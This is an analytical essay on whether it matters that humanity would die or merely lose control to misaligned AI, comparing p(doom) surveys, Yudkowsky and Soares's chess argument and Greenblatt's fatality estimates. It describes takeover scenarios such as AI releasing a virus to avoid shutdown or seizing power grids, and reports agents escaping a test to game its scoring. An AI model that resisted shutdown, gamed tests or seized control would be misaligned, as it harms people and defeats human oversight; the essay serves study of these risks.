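# Does it matter how humanity would lose out to advanced AI, or only that it loses control?

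## What the question asks

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think humans could one day lose control of the systems they build. Some expect that everyone would die as a result. Others think people might live on, well or badly, in a world run by AI systems. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing harm, also disagree about whether the difference matters once control is gone. Four imagined futures illustrate the range of outcomes.

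A group of AI systems in data centres around the world works out that its human operators are about to switch it off. It releases an engineered virus that kills everyone within a month.

In one scenario, AI systems that no one controls any longer cover most of the Earth with factories and power stations. They are not hostile to people, but the waste heat ruins crops and then makes the planet too hot for humans to survive. Humanity dies out over some decades.

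In one scenario, no AI system ever disobeys an order. Companies hand their decisions to AI because their rivals do. Governments do the same, as do people deciding what to read and whom to trust. A century later, elections still take place, but no human vote, strike or purchase changes anything important, and nobody can find a way to reverse this.

In one scenario, AI systems seize every army, mine and power grid in an afternoon without killing anybody, and set aside a stretch of land for humans. The people there are healthy and rich by present standards and can do as they please within its borders, but they will never have any say over anything outside them.

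Humans lose control in all of these futures, but the mode of disempowerment varies. People may die or survive, the change may be sudden or gradual, and AI systems may use force or just make humans unnecessary.

### The basic terms

Loss of control is the point after which humans can no longer steer, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it slightly more broadly, in a passage quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026): no person or institution controls the AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes cases in which humans can still regain control. The dispute over whether it matters how humanity loses out is mostly about cases in which they never do. A footnote in *AI Loss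 of Control Incident Management* points out that even these cases need not lead to extinction.

People can also lose control without any AI rebelling. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI under competitive pressure or out of trust, and active loss of control, in which AI systems bypass human oversight or oppose it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. On this definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI systems merely disrupted the food supply. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree, which a group can lose at one level and keep at another. That is a fair caution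 against treating loss of control as all or nothing, although the four futures above are all extreme cases in which humanity as a whole has lost its say over the things that matter most.

An AI takeover is a narrower event in which AI systems whose goals conflict with what their developers intended seize effectively all power, against the wishes of humans. The virus, the factories and the reserve all involve a takeover. The century of delegation is instead a case of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

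Extinction means that every human is dead. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but can never regain control of their collective future. They might live on a reserve, for example, or vote in elections that change nothing. Some writers use "disempowerment" for both outcomes, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Existential catastrophe, the widest of the terms, is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone survives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines existential risks as threats either to the survival of intelligent life that began on Earth or to its chances of ever developing in a desirable way, and extinction is only one of its four classes. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By these definitions, a population can be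 well fed, safe and content after an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition leaves a little doubt about whether the reserve counts as one, because AI systems might themselves be intelligent life that began on Earth. If they built something splendid outside the boundary, somebody could argue that the potential had not been wasted.

### Harm without malice

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended, though it may be extremely good at pursuing those goals. Developers train current systems on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing in goals line by line. A system may therefore learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Suppose a company wants an AI to resolve customer complaints and rewards it according to how many complaints customers close. The AI may end up aiming to get complaints closed, whether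 or not they are resolved. Nobody will notice the difference until it finds a way to do this without helping anyone.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal, as most people want money. Energy, computing power and safety from rivals would help with almost any large project, so many researchers expect AI systems with very different final goals to seek the same few things. In a small case of this in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to an investigation by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, summarised in SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý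 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, not out of hostility to the company. The attack fell far short of a takeover, but people worry that a takeover could happen in the same way, as a means to some other goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn at length about misaligned AI, wrote in his chapter of the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He added that it may still have another use for the atoms in your body. People have repeated the remark ever since.

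Strictly, this remark claims only that an AI could do enormous harm without being hostile, though it is easy to hear it as a prophecy that everyone will die. Indifference, meaning that the AI gives human welfare no weight for or against as an end in itself, is enough if the AI has some use for human bodies or for the things that keep them alive. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends the remark in *But why would the AI kill us?* with a comparison to horses. Their numbers fell steeply after the invention of the car, but not because people hated them. He adds that horses are still around because some people happen to like them.

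The remark leaves open how much an AI would gain by using up humans or their habitat. It also leaves open whether an AI would be wholly indifferent to people or would care about them a little, as some humans care about horses. Soares concedes, "with some exasperation", that his argument assumes indifference and that he has not argued for it there.

### Prediction, value and action

The question can mean at least three things: whether anyone can predict how humanity would lose out, whether the way it happens affects how bad the outcome is, and whether it affects what people should do now. Writers often slide from one of these questions to another, as in the comments under Soares's post.

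Soares firmly predicts that if an AI is utterly indifferent to humans, it will kill them. When commenters ask whether some remnant of humanity might still survive, perhaps on an asteroid or in a zoo that aliens pay for, he answers that he does not claim much confidence and has not thought about it much. The question seems small to him compared with the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. He has therefore put little work into this prediction because of a judgement about value.

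Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, rejects the prediction. He thinks that an AI takeover is "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", but puts the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. He still ends up close to Soares on what to do. He finds a risk of billions of deaths unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%, so how much he cares about AI risk depends little on the exact figure. He adds that he wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, and that not dying is only part of this.

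Another participant in the same thread objects both to predicting near-certain death and to treating the difference between death and loss of control as unimportant. The commenter writes that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, telling the public to expect it frightens them with something the speaker does not even consider the main point. By the same reasoning, climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares concedes that he should not say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system. But he thinks such confinement is unlikely, and he doubts that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and those close to them.

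Other combinations of views are just as coherent. A mother may think life in a comfortable reserve immeasurably better than the death of her children and still conclude that how humanity loses out makes no difference to what she should support, because keeping misaligned systems from gaining power would prevent both. Someone else may think extinction and permanent disempowerment equally bad but want separate measures against each route, because monitoring AI systems for disobedience would not stop a decline in which every system obeys.

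### One figure for several outcomes

Public discussion rarely distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, and the most commonly quoted figures combine them into a single probability. These figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In one question, respondents estimate how likely further progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

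*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Of these, 1,321 received this wording, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The next round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

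These numbers need some care, apart from the question of what they measure. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

The larger difficulty is that the word "or" combines extinction and disempowerment in a single probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and no chance that it disempowers humans in any other way, gives the same answer as one who is sure that nobody will die but sees a 10% chance of permanent subjection. The words "similarly" and "severe" add to the difficulty, because respondents have to decide how bad disempowerment is before putting a probability on it, and nobody can separate the two judgements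 afterwards. Respondents who consider life in a comfortable reserve nearly as bad as death will count it, while those who consider it tolerable will leave it out.

Another question in the 2023 survey does little to separate extinction from disempowerment. IFLScience reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes of human-level AI, with extinction as the example, while 41% to 51% gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. The gap between these figures can't be read as the share of disempowerment, because extinction is only an example in the first question and one of two alternatives in the second.

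People who repeat the figure often drop the "or". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question, and its title combines the two outcomes as "existential risk". The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about "humanity's doom", which it defined as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. News reports also blur the distinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) cites Christiano, whose quoted words are about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could happen without anyone dying.

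Other people give figures for human extinction specifically. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI drives humans extinct within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate covers a narrower event and a shorter period than the AI Impacts median, though the numbers are similar. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered milder outcomes. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% probability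 of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030, a category that includes a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars.

People in the field often reduce all this to "p(doom)", the speaker's probability that AI ends in disaster. Suppose two researchers both see a 5% chance of extinction and a further 15% chance of permanent disempowerment. If one counts only extinction and the other counts both outcomes, they will report 5% and 20% and appear to disagree. Two others may both say 20% even though one expects extinction in nearly all of those cases and the other expects people to survive in nearly all of them.

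## The view that losing control settles the matter

Some of the best-known writers on AI risk think the worst has already happened once humans lose control, and that what AI systems then do with people matters little by comparison. They would say that two researchers who agree on p(doom) have little worth arguing about, even if one expects humans to go extinct after losing control and the other expects them to survive. They have three reasons, which concern what anyone can predict, how much is lost, and which precautions work. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

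### Predicting the winner

The best-known version of the prediction argument is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at practically every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict between humans and such an AI to be as one-sided as a chess match between a human and a modern chess program.

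They explain the comparison on the book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Stockfish 17 is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but anyone can predict that it will win. They think the same holds for AI systems acting in the world. As a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do next but easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

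Predicting a game's result without predicting its moves can sound like a trick, because the result follows from the moves. Yudkowsky addresses this in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, where he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for either man. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and this belief is testable because he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that he will reach the airport.

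Yudkowsky and Soares divide claims about the future into "hard calls" and "easy calls", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They think it is an easy call that humans would lose to a superintelligence, but a hard call which strategy it would use against them.

The middle part of the book tells a story about an AI named Sable. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, recounts how Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, that the story "isn’t a prediction". They point out that each choice in it may be plausible by itself, but it doesn't take many to make the whole path unlikely. Ten independent details that are each 70% likely have less than a 3% chance of all coming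 true.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write. It begins as soon as possible, since a story set further ahead would need more invented technology. They say it could also begin in other ways. Researchers might find a better way for AI systems to learn or remember, or progress might stall for years until someone discovers a new algorithm. There might also be no breakthrough. AI could spread through the economy while people patch its faults, and things could go mostly fine until one day AI systems acting together would be able to cut humans out if they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, because an ending is predictable when nearly every path leads to it. They invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story. In their experience,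 the optimistic stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

Critics at the AI company Mechanize complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with this title ought to be full of evidence, but that it relies instead on parables and analogies, with one of its three parts entirely fiction. This is a fair warning about the story, because one invented path can show how an ending might come about but not that most other paths end the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree, since they say their case rests on the arguments in the book's first part. The chess comparison therefore has to be judged without relying on the story about Sable.

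This argument works only when the agent's goals are known, as Yudkowsky's own essay shows. He writes that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goals. The rules of chess define a win, and both players want one. Similarly, the passenger has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight. Nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would want, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect training to produce strange preferences that nobody could foresee.

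Without it, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the AI will get what it is after and that humans will lose where they stand in its way. It doesn't establish what happens to them afterwards. Even in chess, checkmate often leaves many of the loser's pieces on the board, and a spectator who is certain that Stockfish will win still can't predict how many pawns its opponent will have left.

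To get from "humans lose" to "humans die", Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that almost anything a superintelligence might want would leave no room for living people. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* repeatedly argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that an AI with almost any project could probably get further with more sunlight and more computers, and that people would die as a side effect of its building, like ants under a skyscraper. If he is right, we can predict this outcome without knowing what the AI wants.

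But this is an argument about what AI systems would want and how much they would gain by using up the Earth, so being more certain about who would win a conflict does not strengthen it. The reviewer for The Argument thought the book was strongest where it argues that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but was as uncertain after reading it as before about whether developers could shape what an AI wants so that it would not kill everyone.

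"Humans lose" also depends on both sides starting with equal forces, as they do in an ordinary game of chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, a modest amateur rated about 1100, played Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. With even forces, titotal estimated the chance of winning at one in a million at best. Stockfish won every game when it lacked only a knight. Titotal won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without two bishops, and about 90% when it started without its queen.

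So a large enough advantage in resources can make up for an enormous gap in skill, and humans would begin a conflict with AI holding nearly all the resources. How reassuring this is depends on whether they would keep them. Stockfish, playing without its queen, can't bring in pieces from outside the game, but an AI could earn money, persuade people to act for it and make thousands of copies of itself. Companies that want AI employees would also give it more resources. The experiment bears mainly on whether humans would lose control, because asking what happens afterwards already assumes that they have lost their advantage.

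### What is lost either way

The second argument is based on a remark by Soares. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said that the difference between an alien zoo and oblivion is small compared with the loss of the cosmic endowment, meaning the resources of the wider universe that humanity could otherwise have used. He included even the lucky case in which people keep a whole star. The argument therefore does not depend on predicting anyone's death.

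Soares is comparing how much value each outcome loses, not claiming that life in a zoo would be as bad as death for the people living it. Let V be the value of the best future that humanity could build with all the resources it could ever reach, and let s be the value of the life left to a few surviving humans. Extinction loses V, while permanent disempowerment loses V − s. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the survivors have a billionth of the resources, then s is about a billionth of V and the two losses are almost identical. Someone can accept this calculation and still think a zoo full of contented people is vastly better than an empty planet. But the result depends on value growing in proportion to resources. If a good life for a few billion people already achieves much of what is worth achieving, s may be a large part of V.

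Soares also counts fewer outcomes as survival than most people would. For example, an AI that cared a little about something like humans might build an improved imitation of them, and he would say that this AI had killed us.

One commenter said that the remark about the zoo seemed to change the subject, since the post had argued that an AI would kill everyone and Soares now appeared to be arguing that things would be pretty bad even if it didn't. Soares replied that he had only been pointing out where he and Christiano agreed, and that his post was about what a wholly indifferent AI would do. Even so, the argument from value works as a fallback. If an AI took over and spared some people, Soares would have been wrong about how humanity would be disempowered but, by his own standard, hardly wrong about how much had been lost.

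### One safeguard for every outcome

A government that feared the engineered virus in particular might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in making vaccines faster. These measures would not stop factories from overheating the planet or free people kept on a reserve. Keeping AI systems under human control would prevent all three outcomes, and nobody would have to work out beforehand which was coming. This is an advantage if the chess argument is right, because a player who can't foresee a stronger opponent's moves can't know which one to guard against.

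Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed reason to expect gaps in any narrow defence. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he describes three ways a takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill to seize or keep power, their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, or they might actively want people dead or altered so drastically that it amounts to death. He thinks a very faint wish to keep humans alive could be enough to protect people from the industry, but would probably do little to stop killing that helped an AI win. Developers who instilled only such a wish would therefore have addressed just one of the three causes of death.

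The argument's weakness is that preventing loss of control is only an aim, and people still have to find measures that achieve it. For example, monitoring for disobedience does nothing about gradual disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the broadest safeguard, which is not to build the systems at all. In *Resources for Chapter 13* they call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. The Argument's reviewer doubts that the world would give up the wealth expected from AI unless it had proof that superintelligence is near and impossible to control.

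Prevention may fail, so it also matters how deadly failure would be. Greenblatt mentions that some measures that would not stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humans lose control, and that everyone dies in half of those cases. One programme would cut the chance of losing control to 19%. Another, at the same cost, would leave it at 20% but halve the chance that everyone dies if control is lost. The first lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5%, and lowers the risk of permanent disempowerment by the same amount. The second lowers the risk of extinction to 5%, but only by turning those deaths into disempowerment. Someone who agrees with Soares that the two outcomes are nearly equal losses will fund the first programme, while someone who mainly wants people to live will fund the second. The practical argument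 is therefore decisive when one measure would completely prevent both outcomes, but it relies on the argument about value when people have to choose between partial measures.

Some people who reject this view's forecast still agree with it about how seriously to take the risk. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and guesses that the chance of extinction after one is about 25%. Yet he writes that it "probably shouldn’t alter your actions much" whether you put that chance at 10% or 90%. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt endorsed another participant's summary of his position, which was that a takeover is "obviously really bad and scary" whether or not it kills everybody. Christiano is about as worried by a 10% risk of billions of deaths as by a 90% one.

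Greenblatt and Christiano don't need Soares's calculation about the cosmic endowment to reach this conclusion, although both also care about the wider future. A 10% chance of billions of deaths is already more than enough reason to act, and raising the figure adds little. This argument is useful for deciding whether to worry about AI takeover at all, but less useful for choosing between the two programmes.

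### What the slogan commits its users to

A person can therefore doubt the book's title and still support its policy. *The statement “IABIED” is true*, an online defence of the title (abbreviated “IABIED”), similarly objects that critics conflate whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true and whether its policy is right.

The title is nonetheless a claim about how humanity would lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to warn that everyone would die, not just that everyone would lose control. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the title does not express complete certainty, and compare themselves to someone warning a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. *The title is reasonable* also says the title is probably true, though with less confidence than Yudkowsky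 and Soares have, and considers their confidence reasonable given what they believe.

The comparison with poison excuses people who use the slogan for leaving out the small chance that they are wrong, but the kind of harm still matters. If a friend is about to drink something that will blind him, stopping him is just as urgent, but a bystander who knows what it will do shouldn't shout that it will kill him. Likewise, people who use the slogan shouldn't tell the public that everyone will die and then, when someone questions that claim, answer that the deaths hardly matter compared with the loss of the galaxies. Many of their listeners care more about the deaths, which is why critics have questioned whether the message is honest. The arguments from value and practice would be just as strong if everybody lived out their days on a reserve, so neither can justify the word "dies". The chess argument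 supports only the claim that everyone loses. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is true only if Yudkowsky and Soares are also right about what a superintelligence would want with the Earth and how little it would care about the people on it.

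## The view that survival is a separate question

Other researchers assign separate probabilities to an AI takeover and to the death of everyone. They think a takeover would be a disaster, but that losing control doesn't by itself determine whether anyone survives. The best-known defenders of this view are the AI risk researchers Christiano, Greenblatt and Carl Shulman, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the online forum LessWrong.

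The chess argument covers only whether humanity would be defeated. They argue that an AI that has defeated humanity may still have some slight reason to spare people, and that even a faint motive might be enough, because keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of its resources. Christiano doubts that anyone understands the psychology of advanced AI well enough to rule such a motive out. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* he said he could see putting the chance that an AI would care a little about humans as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

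### Christiano's separate figures

Christiano said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai reported the remark under the title *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which gave only the higher number and left out the word "takeover". In 2023 Christiano published a list of separate probabilities, largely because people had misread figures he gave on a podcast.

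He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by still smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. This total combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

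Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether doom means that most people die, that AI takes over, or that humanity's future is ruined. The first two figures are almost the same, but by his estimates most people survive in half of takeovers, and nearly half of mass deaths happen without a takeover. In more than half of the futures he counts as ruined, most people are still alive ten years on.

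One reader noticed that dividing 11% by 22% may understate how deadly Christiano thinks a takeover would be, because the 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years. If there were a further 3% chance that a takeover happens and kills most people later, the share of takeovers that do so would rise from 50% to 64%. But Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Of his estimates, only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job.

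Separate figures also show assumptions that a single p(doom) hides. According to another commenter under Christiano's post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Buterin would then expect at least three quarters of bad outcomes to kill everyone by 2050. The commenter's own p(doom) was 60%, but with only a 10% chance of extinction by 2050.

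### Greenblatt's model

Christiano didn't show how he arrived at the share of takeovers that kill most people. Greenblatt tried to estimate it in notes on fatalities he published with Redwood Research in September 2025. All his figures assume that a takeover has already happened, and he counts it as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years as a result. He also counts people as dead if, without their informed consent, an AI changes them so drastically that they become someone else. Uploading (scanning a brain and running the mind as software) counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection.

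The first of his three causes of death is the AI systems' industry, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. But he gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them slightly or because others, such as aliens, would reward it for doing so. He estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a small motive would usually be enough.

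At first he allows a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI is in a great hurry or rival AI systems are racing one another. This gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and protects people. He then lowers the chance of failure to 15% because he thinks it about 30% likely that the AI has a much stronger motive, and the result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

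That leaves 28% of takeovers in which industry kills most people. Greenblatt reduces this to about 25% because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. Within that 25%, he gives a 15% chance that industry kills everyone. He doesn't derive the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anybody, in which case he expects everyone to die. The two figures are consistent if a motive too weak to save most people nearly always saves a few.

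He estimates an 8% chance that AI kills many people because it actively wants to harm them, and a 4% chance that it kills everyone for that reason. If AI takes over and industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle to seize and keep power to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives a 24% chance of extinction. This slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would have led to extinction. If the causes are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt gives "around 25%", which is rounded up a little but consistent with the three figures.

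He also estimates the expected share of people who die, averaged over all the ways a takeover might go. He thinks that everyone dies in 25% of cases and that about 35% of people die on average in the other 75%. That gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of humanity. His other figures roughly reproduce the 35%. They imply that, in takeovers with survivors, industry kills about 16% of people and the seizure of power about 21%. An active wish to harm people adds perhaps 3%. Together these come to 36% if people who would die from more than one cause are counted only once.

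Doubling the danger from each cause in turn shows which input matters most. The table assumes that the causes are independent and that industry kills everyone whenever the AI has no motive to spare them.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| An active wish to harm people is twice as deadly | 26% | 54% |
| The seizure of power is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
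| The AI is twice as likely to have no motive to spare humans (30%) | 36% | 60% |

The AI's motive to spare people has the largest effect on whether anyone survives. The number of deaths depends even more on how bloody the takeover is, because a takeover can kill billions of people without killing everyone. Whether a small motive fails 15% or 20% of the time matters much less, changing the chance that industry kills most people by about four points. The 30% figure is a mild revision to the chance that the AI has no such motive, and some people who accept Greenblatt's reasoning would put it far higher.

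### Other estimates

One reader of the Redwood Research post found the structure of the argument reasonable but put the chance that an AI would care about humans even "a little bit" at no more than 10% to 15%. Like Greenblatt's 85%, this figure includes any chance of payment from aliens. Using the reader's figure and leaving the rest of the model unchanged would raise the chance of extinction from 22% to between 86% and 91%. This one estimate can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between Greenblatt and someone who expects everyone to die.

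Another participant in the longer discussion of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that an AI would spare people out of kindness at about 25% at most, and the chance that it would spare them because someone would pay it to at 50% at most. If the two are independent, at least one would apply in at most 62.5% of takeovers, and the chance of extinction would be at least 43%.

Greenblatt broke down his figure in the same discussion, giving a 35% chance that the AI cares enough about humans for their own sake and a 75% chance that compensation would give it enough reason. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to the 85% in his notes. But he agreed with a critic that they are correlated, and the 75% applies only to AI systems that take that kind of bargain seriously, so 85% looks somewhat too high on his own numbers.

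He had become less optimistic by then. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that industry kills more than half of humanity, and a 25% chance of something "effectively like extinction". If the 25% refers to industry alone, which he had earlier put at 15%, his total estimate for extinction would be about 32%.

He had also changed his estimates before he wrote the notes. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely given a takeover. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of humanity dies and a 20% chance that more than 99% does. He began the September 2025 notes to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did, but people now mostly cite them against predictions of certain extinction.

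John Clark Levin, who wrote a reply to the notes, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks it would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident, since most accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that kills around half the passengers. Similarly, Levin expects a superintelligence either to do people little harm or to have far more power than it needs to kill them all.

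Levin's 89% depends partly on how he divides the possibilities. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if about half of people die in the middle group and every takeover belongs to the first two groups, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 0.89. But a takeover in which AI systems seized all power without killing anybody would belong to the 63%. If bloodless takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the expected share of people killed after a takeover would fall to about 70%. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly about which events to include, although Levin also has substantive reasons for expecting more deaths.

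These numbers are all guesses. No AI has ever taken over, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often people survive, and the forecasters can't check how accurate their earlier guesses were. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort", and when LessWrong's editors chose to feature them, he was sorry that they had no better post on the subject. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which judgements lead to which conclusion, but it doesn't make those judgements more reliable, including the one that an AI is 85% likely to have some motive to spare people.

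### Survival as the likely default

Nesov goes further than Christiano or Greenblatt. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that if AI development continues on its present course and soon produces AI that can advance technology without human help, humans will probably survive and live well but never regain control.

Nesov arrives at this by asking why humans drive some animals to extinction and treat others badly. Species tend to die out when preserving them is difficult or takes a lot of resources. Farm animals suffer because people get something useful out of them. He thinks neither reason would apply to humans under a sufficiently advanced superintelligence. It would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them. Once it was strong enough to have nothing to fear from them, it could also keep them alive with very few resources.

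Nesov expects a good quality of life for a related reason. Today people go without medicine or decent housing partly because these take skill and labour to provide, but a superintelligence would have as much skill as it needed. Only matter and energy would stay scarce. If it kept humans at all, it could give them the best life that their allotted resources allowed, but they would lack room to grow. He puts the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach at about 4 billion, of which humans would get a tiny share. This would limit how long their civilisation could last and how far anyone in it could develop. Permanent disempowerment would be the one hardship that the superintelligence couldn't relieve without giving up resources that it wanted for itself.

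Nesov acknowledges that all this depends on the AI having at least a slight regard for human welfare, but he thinks training on human writing might be enough to produce it. He suggests that most humans wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. But Greenblatt's model depends mainly on the same assumption, so Nesov's default doesn't independently support Greenblatt's figures, and someone who rejects the 85% will reject the default too.

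One commenter objected that the outcome is fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would have a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. This would be a serious problem if the range in between were narrow. But suppose that keeping humans alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources and giving them a real share of power requires a tenth. An AI that divided its resources in proportion to how much it cared could then care nearly 100 million times as much as the minimum needed for human survival and still leave humans powerless. The objection is stronger for an AI that puts all its resources into whatever it values most, because caring slightly about humans might then do nothing for them.

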